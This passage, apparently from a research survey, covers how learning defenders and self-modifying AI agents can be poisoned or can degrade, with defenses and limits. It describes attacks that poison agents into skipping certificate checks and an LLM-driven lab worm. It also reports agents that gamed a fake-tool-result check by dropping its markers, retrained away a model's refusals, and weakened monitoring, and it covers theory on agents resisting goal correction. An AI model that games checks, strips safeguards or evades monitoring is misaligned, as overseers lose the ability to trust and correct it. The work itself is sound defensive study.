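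Polygraph also had a statistical signature, which adds up a score for every suspicious string in a message. The decoys carried fragments of ordinary web requests to mislead it. In one test, a filter sensitive enough to catch the worm also blocked 11.74 percent of harmless requests, and any less sensitive filter missed every copy of the worm.

Perdisci and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of Polygraph because its software was not public. With one decoy per worm, making half the suspicious pool decoys, all three of Polygraph's signature types failed together in 44 percent of 45 trials. Two decoys per worm raised this to 62 percent. In 20 trials with different text fragments, the figures were 20 percent with one decoy per worm and 85 percent with two.

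One remedy is to run the vulnerable program under close observation and add a message to the suspicious pool only if it breaks in, which keeps the decoys out. *Paragraph* (Newsome, Karp and Song, 2006) showed that this is not enough, because the attacker still writes the worm and can add useless strings to it. A generator that keeps every string common to all its samples will keep some of these extras, and its signature will miss any later copy that lacks one of them.

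Suppose the attacker has α extra strings and includes each one in a given copy with probability p. A signature made from s samples is then expected to miss this fraction of later copies:

F = 1 − p^(α × p^s)

If each of 400 extra strings appears in a copy with probability 0.995, about 242 of them appear in all of the first 100 samples, so the signature requires them. Only about 30 percent of new copies contain all 242, and the signature misses the rest.

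A worm can do more damage if it can tell when the defense has changed. It first includes all the extra strings in every copy. Once the defender uses a signature that requires them, the worm leaves one out and gets through until a new signature is issued, then leaves out another. Newsome and colleagues modeled this for a worm spreading among a million vulnerable computers, with the defender watching 1,000 addresses. For a polymorphic worm without the extra strings, they assumed that five samples were enough to produce a correct signature. That signature stopped the worm after 4,990 infections. With the extra strings, the worm infected 330,000 computers, even though the model favored the defender by having every new signature reach every filter instantly.

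Polygraph's statistical signatures resisted this trick because Polygraph set their threshold by the number of false alarms on harmless traffic. Extra strings in the worm don't affect that number as long as they are absent from harmless traffic. A later generator, Hamsa, stopped adding strings once a signature was specific enough, and missed only 5 percent of copies, compared with 70 percent for Polygraph. Better design therefore helps, but only within limits. Venkataraman, Blum and Song (2008), in *Limits of Learning-Based Signature Generation with Adversaries*, derived lower bounds on how quickly any generator that extracts patterns from traffic can arrive at a correct signature against an adversary.

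### Turning the defender against its host

A useless signature leaves the host about as exposed as before, but a harmful one does damage that the malware might not have managed alone. Newsome and colleagues described a worm that carries strings typical of one kind of legitimate traffic, chosen by the attacker, so that a statistical filter must either let the worm through or block that traffic too. Chung and Mok (2006) named this type of attack and demonstrated its practical impact in *Allergy Attack Against Automatic Signature Generation*.

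One precaution is to test each new signature on stored samples of normal traffic and reject it if it blocks any of them. In *Advanced Allergy Attacks*, Chung and Mok (2007) devised two attacks that this check cannot stop. Their analysis and experiments with Polygraph and Hamsa indicated that the attacks would block between 10 and 100 percent of web requests to CNN, Amazon and Google. Newsome and colleagues pointed out that an attacker can also plant strings in normal traffic before finding a flaw to exploit, so even old samples may contain them.

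An adaptive defense agent is a good target for such attacks because it has powers that the malware may lack, such as quarantining or deleting software. Malware confined to the maintenance computer may be unable to silence the brake controller, but it might get the agent to adopt a rule that silences it. An agent with fixed rules can also silence the controller by mistake, and malware can trigger any response already in those rules, but it can't get the agent to learn new ones.

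### When a program builds its own successor

A flaw in an agent that writes its own next version is harder to remove than a bad signature, which is a single rule that people can delete once they notice it. Thompson described the classic case in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

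Thompson made two alterations to a compiler. The first inserted a backdoor when the compiler translated the login program. The second inserted both alterations when it translated the compiler's own source code. An attacker could then remove the alterations from that source. Anyone who inspected it would find nothing wrong, but translating it with the existing compiler would produce another compromised compiler. Thompson's moral was that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

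A self-modifying agent resembles such a compiler, because the current version writes the next one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, Roesner and Kohno asked whether an attacker could plant a lasting flaw in such an agent without access to its code. They attacked the Darwin Gödel Machine, SICA and Hyperagents, which all score themselves on test tasks and edit their own scaffolds. In their experiments, the attacker controls only the tasks. A real attacker might publish a new set of tasks and wait for someone to use it, or circulate an altered copy of a well-known set.

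The main experiment concerned certificates, which a program checks to confirm that it has reached the right server. If the program skips the check, someone on the network can impersonate the server and read or alter the data. Roesner and Kohno wrote five tasks that asked for code to fetch data over a secure connection. In the poisoned set, no recognized authority had issued the test servers' certificates, so the code could pass only by skipping the check. The clean set was identical except that its certificates were valid.

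Each agent then modified itself using one set or the other, for 12 generations with the Darwin Gödel Machine, four with SICA and five with Hyperagents. Roesner and Kohno gave the resulting agents ten new tasks with ordinary web addresses, valid certificates and no hint that the check should be off. The agents attempted each task three times, so every run yielded 30 solutions. The table shows how many of the 30 skipped the check, with two figures where there were two runs.

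| Agent | Language model | After poisoned tests | After clean tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | not tested |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | not tested |
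| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

The flaw also appeared in larger tasks where the secure connection was incidental, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. Agents from the successful runs skipped the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the original agents never did.

### Where the attack failed

The Darwin Gödel Machine was not vulnerable as published. Its prompt for diagnosing weaknesses focuses on improving general coding ability, and in preliminary runs the system never proposed the kind of tool the attack depends on. Roesner and Kohno therefore rewrote the prompt to encourage tools that generate reusable code. An attacker who controls only the tests could not have made this change, so the results for that system show the risk of a different design.

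Even with the new prompt, the outcome depended on the model. In one of its two runs, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that skipped the check by default, but it never used the tool and wrote safe code directly instead. Qwen3.5-397B built such tools in both runs and used them almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of late 2025, built a tool that looked for proper certificates in one run. In the other, it built a tool that kept the check on by default.

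The same Claude model did not resist poisoning under SICA and Hyperagents, whose prompts set only a broad goal of improvement. Its resistance depended on the scaffold as well as the model. A more capable model may be easier to poison in some ways. In preliminary runs, an error left the reference solutions in the history of the project files. The researchers observed only Claude Sonnet 4.5 finding them, and reading the insecure solutions made it more susceptible until the researchers corrected the error.

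Other flaws spread less reliably. One poisoned set of tests rewarded adding a hidden command that made a program hand over all its records. It produced a lasting flaw in only one of two runs, on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine with Qwen3.5-397B, where 12 of 30 solutions contained the command. SICA and Hyperagents correctly identified why they were failing those tests but didn't make adding the command a general habit. Roesner and Kohno found that models tended to treat the command as a peculiarity of the tests, whereas skipping a certificate check is a familiar shortcut in ordinary programs.

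They had more success with a flaw that makes a program accept forged access tokens. It appeared in 43 of 48 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 15 of 48 from SICA and 35 of 48 from Hyperagents. A flaw in how programs load configuration files appeared in 30 of 30, 9 of 30 and 23 of 30 solutions respectively, although SICA and Hyperagents ended up with a less dangerous variant. Each agent had only one run per flaw, so the differences between agents may be partly due to chance.

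### Reviewers and later tests that missed the flaw

As a safeguard in SICA, a committee of three language-model reviewers, each with different instructions, examines every proposed change. In the runs with Qwen3.5-397B, all three endorsed omitting the certificate check everywhere as a way to raise the score. Their objections were about complexity and testing.

In the run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the part of SICA that writes the changes flagged the new instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and proposed limiting it. The committee only asked for the guidance to be simplified, and the instruction stayed in the final version because skipping the check passed the tests.

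The effect of a change can also be hard to predict from its wording. One of SICA's new instructions told the agent to skip the check for self-signed certificates. A reviewer who read only the instruction might have approved it, since skipping the check is sometimes reasonable on a private network. But the agent also skipped the check when it wrote code for public sites with valid certificates.

Roesner and Kohno then took one contaminated version of each agent and let it modify itself for up to ten more generations on other tests. The next table again shows the number of insecure solutions out of 30.

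| Tests used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same poisoned tests | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean version of those tests | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| General security tests plus one on certificates | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Tests written to penalize this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean tests failed to remove the flaw because code that skips the check still works when the certificate is valid. The rule exempting tire reports would also survive any test that contained no malicious tire reports. The general security tests failed because their certificate task did not indicate that the address would be a secure one. The flaw therefore appeared only about half the time, and the tests put little pressure on the agent to remove it.

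Only tests that resembled the poisoned ones and penalized the flaw made a large difference, and writing them required knowing the flaw. Even then, the altered Darwin Gödel Machine added a safe tool but kept the insecure one. SICA kept a restricted form of its instruction, but Hyperagents deleted the instruction.

### From coding agents to a vehicle under attack

None of these agents was defending a computer, and the attacker influenced them through tests that someone else had supplied. An agent on a vehicle would build some of its tests from attacks recorded on its own host. Malware on that host could shape the tests through the attacks it carries out, without having to publish anything or tamper with a file.

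But every task in the poisoned sets pushed the agent toward the same flaw, and Roesner and Kohno leave open whether a few poisoned tasks among many clean ones would have the same effect. That question matters on a vehicle, where engineers would preload most of the tests and malware could influence only those added later. If the preloaded tests determine most of the score, a few planted attacks may have little effect. But an agent looking for new weaknesses will concentrate on the tests it fails, which are likely to be recent. With so few attacks on record, planted ones could make up most of the agent's evidence about what needs fixing.

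### Malware that adapts as well

An attacker who poisons a learning defender has to guess how it will respond, or watch it and adjust. Most of the tricks from 2006 followed a plan written in advance. Malware that could infer the defender's behavior on its own might do better, but none of the experiments described here combined such malware with poisoning.

By 2006, a few worms in circulation could already scramble their own code, mostly in simple ways, as Perdisci and colleagues noted. Scrambling changes how a worm looks but not how it attacks. A worm that carries a language model can also change its method of attack.

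In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built an adaptive worm in a laboratory. It runs an openly available language model on the graphics processor of a machine it has captured. The worm uses the model to examine each new target, devise an attack and revise the attack if it fails. Captured machines too weak to run the model send their prompts to one that can. The worm needs no commercial AI service, so no provider can cut it off.

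The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common weaknesses, and ran each trial for seven days. On average, it gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published advisories during the attack and used them to exploit three flaws that had become public only after its model's training ended.

This was a laboratory demonstration, not evidence that anyone has released such a worm. Guan and colleagues planted the weaknesses themselves and deliberately left out features that would help the worm hide. They did not test it against a defender that learns, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a worm could poison such a defender.

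Malware of this kind would be hard to run on a disconnected vehicle, because jamming that cuts the agent off from remote computers would also cut the malware off from a model running elsewhere. But if engineers install a processor powerful enough to run a language model so that the agent can rewrite itself, malware could use that processor to run its own model.

### Defenses and their measured limits

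An agent can record where each input came from and give more weight to sources that the malware can't reach. A digital signature on the preloaded tests, for example, would reveal an altered copy. But an agent that trusts only what it brought along can't learn about new malware, and data from the host can mislead even when its origin is certain. In the model by Newsome and colleagues, the learned signatures failed even though every sample was a genuine worm with a correct label.

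Newsome and colleagues and Perdisci and colleagues both recommended analyzing what an input does as well as what it looks like. A defender who watches a vulnerable program during a break-in can identify the bytes that caused it and ignore the irrelevant ones. This monitoring slows the program significantly, which is a problem on a small processor. Neither team measured how well the monitoring withstands an attacker who expects it.

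Held-out security tests, which the agent never uses to guide its changes, can also help, to the extent that the people who wrote them anticipated the flaw. In Roesner and Kohno's experiments, general security tests barely affected the flaw, even when the agent used them to guide further changes. Roesner and Kohno also suggest that an agent could always combine outside tests with a built-in set that rewards secure behavior, but they didn't try this.

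A prompt that forbids task-specific changes appears to have protected the original Darwin Gödel Machine from poisoning, probably by accident. Its designers wrote the prompt to stop the system from tailoring itself to its tests. Roesner and Kohno caution that the systems they compared also used different models, so they can't say how much of the difference is due to the prompts. The rule has a serious drawback for a defense agent, because many of the changes it needs are specific to one kind of attack. Examples include a detector for slow port scans and ClearView's patch for the negative text length in Firefox. A prompt strict enough to block a planted exemption for tire reports might block these changes too.

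Roesner and Kohno also added a fourth reviewer to SICA's committee and told it to veto any change that raised security concerns. In the first generation, it approved skipping the certificate check, reasoning that the exception applied only to test environments and that strict checking would fail the tests. Half of the solutions to the neutral tasks were then insecure. In the next generation, it objected that the change traded security for a better score, and all the solutions were secure. This was a single experiment with one model, and the reviewer's opinion was still weighed against the test score. Roesner and Kohno propose, but have not tested, a veto that the system enforces regardless of the score.

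## How an agent can weaken its own safeguards without an attacker

An agent can also lose a safeguard when no malware is involved. Systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine favor changes that raise a score. If the score doesn't measure a safeguard, a change that removes it isn't penalized. If the safeguard also takes time or blocks useful actions, removing it raises the score.

Suppose the agent on the parked vehicle checks its rules of engagement before it quarantines a program. The check takes half a second and sometimes stops the agent from acting. The agent tests a version without the check on recorded attacks, and that version contains the malware sooner. None of the recorded attacks involved a program that the rules protect, so the test shows the gain in speed but not the harm that removing the check can cause. The agent installs the new version and, weeks later, quarantines the braking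 software, which the rules protect.

SICA's ranking formula rewards speed, so a safeguard that adds 30 seconds to each task lowers the formula's result by 0.025, as much as losing five percentage points on the benchmark. A search that follows the formula will drop the safeguard unless removing it lowers the benchmark score by more than five points.

Zhang and colleagues warned that if the benchmarks for their Darwin Gödel Machine leave out safety, repeated self-modification could move each generation further from what its designers intended. They found no harmful behavior in their agents, which worked on coding tasks inside sandboxes.

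### Training that erodes refusals

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in existing self-improving systems. They call self-modification "misevolution" when it leads to unintended and possibly harmful results. They studied changes to an agent's language model, memory, tools and workflow (the order in which it calls the model and combines the answers). Many of their tests measure how often an agent refuses harmful requests, such as writing malware. A defense agent has other safeguards, but refusal is a reasonable stand-in for them because the tasks the tested agents practiced on did not reward refusing.

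In one of the systems, Absolute-Zero, a model sets itself coding problems, solves them and trains on the results. In another, AgentGen, a language model generates planning tasks for an agent to train on. Every model that Shao and colleagues tested from these two systems was less safe after training. When they trained two Absolute-Zero models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps, safety declined gradually. Models became less safe even when their self-generated data contained nothing explicitly harmful, so screening the data for harmful material would not have been enough to prevent this.

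A third system, SEAgent, operates a computer through its screen and trains on tasks chosen from its recent failures. Before this training, it refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing websites. In the examples Shao and colleagues describe, the trained version followed the instructions and clicked on the phishing sites.

### Memories that reward shortcuts

An agent's memory can change its behavior even when its model stays the same. SE-Agent, a coding agent, distills strategies from past attempts and adds them to its prompt for later tasks. Shao and colleagues ran it with the large open model Qwen3-Coder-480B, let it build up strategies over three rounds on SWE-bench Verified, and then gave it 160 requests for malicious code. It refused 99.4 percent of them without the strategies and 54.4 percent with them. It produced the harmful code for 0.6 percent of requests without the strategies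 and 20.6 percent with them, an increase less than half as large as the drop in refusals.

The strategies came from fixing ordinary software bugs. The comparison doesn't show whether their advice weakened the refusals or any long text about coding would have had the same effect. Either explanation is a problem for an agent that has to keep its safeguards.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each gave the agent a record of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one case, a medical agent offered a user who had been shot only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The seven models tested took actions that harmed the user or the business in 71.8 percent of cases on average, and in none when they had no memory. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the results show how models respond to a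 misleading record but not how often an agent would create one itself.

A longer simulation showed one way this could happen. A customer-service agent handled 100 rounds of requests, and the researchers tested it on ten queries every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe, so a safety check at round 50 would have found nothing wrong. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned to associate refunds with high ratings.

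The AICA sketch that stores past episodes with scores has the same weakness. Suppose restarting the navigation computer clears an alarm three times while the vehicle is parked, and each episode earns a high score. The agent may then restart the computer while the vehicle is moving, because the stored episodes are accurate but don't include the fact that the vehicle was parked.

### Tools that outlive their first use

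Agents can write a tool for one task and reuse it where it is unsafe. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks, each built around a different kind of security flaw. In one pair, the agent first had to extract an archive and could save the tool it wrote to do so. The second task gave it an archive that might contain a file path crafted to reach the system's password file.

Across eight models, the agent handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 percent of cases on average, ranging from 56 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76 percent for GPT-4o. The saved tool was flawed in 34.5 percent of all cases, and in another 31 percent the tool was sound but the agent used it without a check that the new situation required. Inspecting each tool when the agent creates it could therefore prevent only about half of these failures. The figures don't prove that reuse caused the flaws, since a model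 might write equally insecure code from scratch.

The inspection would also have to be quick. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, a software agent that changes its own scaffold, especially its tools, while it works on a task. Such an agent could use a new tool within minutes of writing it.

### A workflow that prefers complete answers

Shao and colleagues ran AFlow, a program that searches for better workflows, for 20 rounds on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. The starting workflow had a single step, in which the model writes an answer. In the best workflow AFlow found, the model writes three solutions and then combines them or picks one. The Darwin Gödel Machine added a similar feature to itself, and nothing about the feature looks dangerous.

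On the requests for malicious code, however, refusals fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent and successful attacks rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent. The selection step favored detailed answers. In one case it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages simulating the communication.

Selection alone could have produced an effect of about this size. If the three attempts were independent, and the last step preferred any answer to a refusal, the agent would refuse only when all three attempts did. That would happen in 0.363³, or 4.8 percent, of cases, close to the 5.6 percent measured. Attempts by one model at the same request are not independent, so the match may be partly a coincidence. But a defense agent that draws up several plans and picks the most thorough will tend to reject the plan that leaves the brake controller alone.

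### How much the countermeasures recovered

Shao and colleagues tried simple remedies for most of these problems. For memory, they told the agent to treat its memories as references and decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to pay attention to safety. The table shows the results.

| Part changed | Measure | Before | After | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
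| Memory, SE-Agent | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory, SE-Agent | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory, handwritten records | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow, AFlow | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow, AFlow | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

These instructions recovered between about 20 and 38 percent of what the agents had lost. Retraining helped less. Additional safety training raised one Absolute-Zero model's share of safe answers from 59.5 to 62.75 percent, still below its original level. For tools that the agent writes, Shao and colleagues proposed scanning each new tool for flaws and having a model check it again before reuse, but they did not test this.

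The largest improvement came on a problem that does involve an attacker. When the researchers hid malicious code in popular software projects and asked agents to turn them into tools, no model refused more than 7.28 percent of the time. The refusal rate rose to 69 percent for Qwen3-235B and 68.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash when the researchers told the agents to assess safety first. Both models still accepted nearly a third of the malicious projects.

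Most of these remedies are sentences in a prompt. An agent that can rewrite its prompt can delete them, and if they lower its score, a search for higher scores will favor versions without them. Shao and colleagues also recommend that people review any attempt to change an agent's basic goals or safety limits, but they can't do this while the agent is disconnected.

### Gaming a check on the agent's own output

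The obvious solution seems to be adding the missing safeguard to the score, and Zhang and colleagues tried a version of this. They had noticed that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when given a very long prompt, sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool call and its result without running the tool. In one example, it reported that six software tests had passed when it had not run any. An agent that invents test results can't check its own changes, so the researchers gave the Darwin Gödel Machine the task of eliminating this behavior.

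To help detect false reports of tool use, the scaffold added special markers to the record whenever the agent really used a tool. A model imitating that record tended to copy the markers into its own text, where the checking program could find them. Each agent attempted three tasks and could score up to 2.0, with one part of the score for avoiding false reports and another for using tools in every call to the model.

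Over 150 rounds, the system produced one agent that scored 1.67 by reducing the problem somewhat. Another reached the perfect 2.0 after only two modifications because it had stopped writing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but the checking program could not detect them without the markers.

The edit looked like routine tidying because it replaced the markers with something described in its comments as a structured format. It is hard to tell whether the model meant to defeat the check, but the outcome is the same either way, because a system that selects by score would rank this agent above the one that had made real progress. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking program from the agents during self-modification. Gaming still occurred, though less often than when the agents could see the program.

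The score of 1.67 shows that measuring a safeguard can improve it. But the measurement depended on a record that the agent's own code produced. If the agent on the vehicle writes the log that its monitor reads, a change in the log's format could stop the monitor from raising alerts in the same way. This is a reason to keep monitors, and the data they depend on, where the agent cannot change them.

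### Replacing a model to repair an application

An agent may modify itself without being asked. In September 2026, the AI security lab Irregular reported a test in which a coding agent maintained an application that translated ordinary requests into "kelp", an invented query language. According to TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, the testers told the agent that users kept getting wrong answers, asked it to make sure the application handled the queries, and gave it full access to the system's command line.

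The agent trained the language model behind the application on additional data and installed the result, although it could have edited the application's code instead. The agent ran on the same model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, so it had also changed itself. Irregular had planted six invented values in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them: an access key, an email address and a home address. This kind of repair can copy private data into a model that anyone using the application can question.

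In another test, Irregular trained the model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies and told the agent that the application was refusing too much. The model would not supply answers about the companies, so the agent wrote a program that generated training examples containing their names. Training on these examples removed the refusal. The request came close to asking for that result, so this test is weaker evidence of an unwanted change than the first. Still, it shows that an agent able to retrain a model can remove a restriction stored in the model's weights. TechRadar gives no success rates, so the tests don't show how often agents would make such changes.

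OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing routine internal coding jobs had weakened parts of its monitoring after taking ordinary instructions as permission, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Parts Of An Internal Monitoring System*.

### When an agent has reason to keep its goals

A sufficiently careful agent might avoid such changes on its own. If its goal is to protect the vehicle, it has no reason to adopt a different goal, because the vehicle would then be less safe. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) works out when this argument holds.

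In their model, the agent at each step chooses an action and also the program that will choose its next action. A utility function u assigns each moment a value between 0 and 1, based on the history h up to that point. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. The agent's performance is the expected value of

u₁(h₁) + γu₁(h₂) + γ²u₁(h₃) + …

where u₁ is the utility function that its designers gave it. What the agent does with its freedom to change depends on how it predicts and values the future.

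A "hedonistic" agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. Its best move is to install a utility function that always returns 1, because this gives it the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), whatever happens to the vehicle.

An "ignorant" agent judges the future by its current utility function but predicts its own actions as if its program would never change. A modification doesn't affect that prediction, so the agent is indifferent to it and may wreck itself by accident.

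A "realistic" agent also uses its current utility function, but it predicts what the modified program would actually do. Everitt and colleagues proved that if such an agent starts with an optimal program, every program it later adopts will act just as well by the original utility function. If a successor would respond badly to some event, switching to it has a lower expected value than keeping the present program, because the agent gives every event a nonzero probability. An optimal agent therefore doesn't switch, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

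Hibbard had reached a similar conclusion in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where the agent modifies itself only if the change is a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues also allow changes that tie with the present program, and show that these are harmless. Their result applies to ties in true expected value, not to ties in test results. Two versions of a defense agent can tie on a set of recorded attacks even though only one still consults the rules of engagement.

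### How far the result covers rules and code

The theorem covers changes to rules and code as well as goals, because the agent can replace its whole program. It is hard to apply because it assumes that the agent starts out optimal and knows what each modification will do to its future behavior. No agent described so far meets either condition. The Darwin Gödel Machine and SICA test their changes because they can't predict the effects.

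Everitt and colleagues also assume that a modification affects the world only through the actions the new program chooses. On a shared host, a larger program that chooses the same actions may still slow other software or make the agent easier for malware to notice.

The theorem doesn't cover tampering with evidence. Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that plays chess for reward. A realistic agent would not rewrite its goal, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins. The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers are closer to this case, because the scoring rule stayed the same but the record it used changed.

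Where the theorem applies, a realistic agent protects its original utility function whether or not the designers specified it correctly, so it will resist their attempts to change it. But AICA requires an agent that accepts correction from its control node. Everitt and colleagues add that a realistic agent may remove its own tendency to explore if exploring lowers the utility it expects. That would be a serious loss for a defender facing unfamiliar malware.

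### When small errors compound

*Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) shows that the guarantee no longer holds for agents that aren't perfectly rational. Self-modification may make their performance deteriorate exponentially, and an agent that began with the right goals may gradually lose them. How bad this gets depends on the kind of imperfection and its size. The paper examines agents that don't always choose the best action, have goals slightly different from human values, have an inaccurate model of their environment, or give the wrong weight to the future.

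A simple calculation, separate from their model, shows how errors can compound. If each change preserves 98 percent of an agent's performance on average, the loss from one change is hard to notice in a small test. After 50 changes, about 36 percent of the original performance remains (0.98⁵⁰). An agent without these powers could make the same small mistakes, but they would not affect how it makes its next decision about itself.

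A defense agent is likely to have all four imperfections. Its model of the host is incomplete, it has little time to find the best action, and its designers can't write down everything they value. It may also give too much weight to the current attack and too little to the rest of the voyage. Tětek and colleagues show that such an agent can decline, but they don't show how quickly it will. Their result concerns an agent free to act on its own flawed judgment. Outside tests can interrupt the decline if they measure what the agent is losing.

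The experiments by Shao and colleagues fit this theory only in part. Absolute-Zero became less safe gradually over 200 training steps, which looks like accumulated error, although the experiment can't confirm that the theory explains the cause. The customer-service agent, however, changed abruptly after a single refund. Limiting the number of unreviewed changes would help against a gradual decline, but it would not stop one bad change from doing most of the damage.

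## Checking a change before it is installed

A single bad change can cause most of the damage, so a disconnected agent has to judge each change before running it. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no checker can correctly decide for every program whether it is safe.

By Rice's theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioral property. A property is behavioral if it concerns what the program does ("never deletes the braking software") rather than how its text looks ("has fewer than 500 lines"). It is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it.

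*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) explains why no checker can correctly judge every program, using the example of a program designed to defeat its checker. The program contains a copy of the checker and runs it on its own text. If the checker approves, the program misbehaves, and if the checker objects, the program behaves perfectly. The checker therefore either gives the wrong answer or never finishes. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle a checker could go through all its states, but even one kilobyte of memory has 2^8192 states, far too many to check.

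The theorem only rules out a checker that is right about every program, so useful checkers are still possible. A checker can approve the programs it can show to be safe and reject all others, including some that are safe. It can also be designed to accept only programs built in a restricted way. Melo and colleagues point out that engineers can build an unlimited number of programs with a proven property by starting from parts that have it and combining them only by operations that preserve it.

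*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies Rice's theorem to self-modification. It argues that no algorithm can determine, from a system's current certified safety, whether the system will still be safe after its next change. It concludes that lasting certification is possible only for systems whose behavior has stopped evolving. That conclusion follows for a system that can change in any way. An agent that installs only changes approved by a conservative checker can keep changing, but the checker will reject some good changes, perhaps including the only detector that would have caught the malware.

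### What a clean test run is worth

Testing asks the least of the agent, which only has to run the candidate and watch for failures. Suppose a new detector wrongly silences the brake controller in a fraction p of all situations. The chance that n independent tests all miss this is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5 percent gives

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three: after n tests without a failure, they can say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

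Bounding the error rate at 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 tests with no failures, or three and a half days at ten seconds per test. If one test fails, the agent needs about 47,000 tests in total for the same bound. An agent that meets this bound and makes 1,000 decisions a day could still make a wrong one every ten days.

The calculation also covers only one candidate. A candidate whose failure rate is exactly at the bound has a 5 percent chance of passing. If the agent writes 20 such candidates and gives each its own set of tests, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent. Agents can write more candidates than that, and the Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 versions in one experiment.

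An adversary causes a worse problem, because the rule of three assumes that the tests are random draws from the situations the agent will meet, and the adversary chooses those situations. Suppose the new detector ignores any message whose four-byte identifier has one particular value. There are about 4.3 billion possible values, so 30,000 random messages have roughly a 1 in 140,000 chance of including it. An adversary who knows the value can put it in every message, and the detector will then miss all of them.

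### Wrong patches that pass their tests

Real test suites are much smaller than 30,000 independent trials, and wrong patches often pass them. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined patches that were written by three language-model systems and had passed SWE-bench's tests. The benchmark normally runs only the test files that developers changed when they fixed the bug, so the researchers first ran the projects' full test suites. They then had a language model write tests to expose differences in behavior between each remaining patch and the developers' own. They found that 29.6 percent of the patches behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and found 28.6 percent certainly incorrect.

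In one example, a geometry program wrongly reported an error about imaginary coordinates whenever a certain option was off. The patch stopped the error by skipping the check when the option was off, so the program then accepted coordinates that really were imaginary. An agent could similarly "repair" a detector that raises too many false alarms by skipping its check.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for such gaps systematically. They had a language model write plausible but wrong variants of each correct patch. When a variant passed the existing tests, the model wrote new tests to reject it. In one case, 25 patches gave a password directly to a function that accepts only text, and the original tests missed the mistake because they tried only text passwords. The stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score from 78.8 to 62.2 percent.

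METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) judged patches by a different standard, whether a project's maintainers would accept them. Maintainers may reject code that works, and METR notes that the agents could not respond to feedback, so the results do not show how often the patches were faulty.

| Measured by | Further check on patches that had passed | Share that failed it |
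|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | The projects' full test suites | 7.8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Comparison with the developers' patch, then inspection | About 11% (estimate) |
| Yu and colleagues | Strengthened tests, on 11,041 patches from 30 agents | 19.8% |
| METR | Maintainers' willingness to accept the patch | About half |

The rows describe different patches and different standards. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) audited 33 studies of this kind in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* and declined to combine them into one rate because of these differences. They also warn that stronger tests can reject valid patches, because a correct repair can behave differently from the developers' version.

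Two older findings in their audit matter for an agent that tests itself. First, when early repair systems patched the PHP interpreter, the test setup used the patched interpreter to help evaluate its own tests. A defense agent would repeat this mistake if it used a rewritten log reader to read the results of testing that log reader. Second, in two classical repair systems, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the system accepted an early patch that passed, letting it consider more kinds of repair made it find fewer correct patches.

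### Tests for an agent's own code

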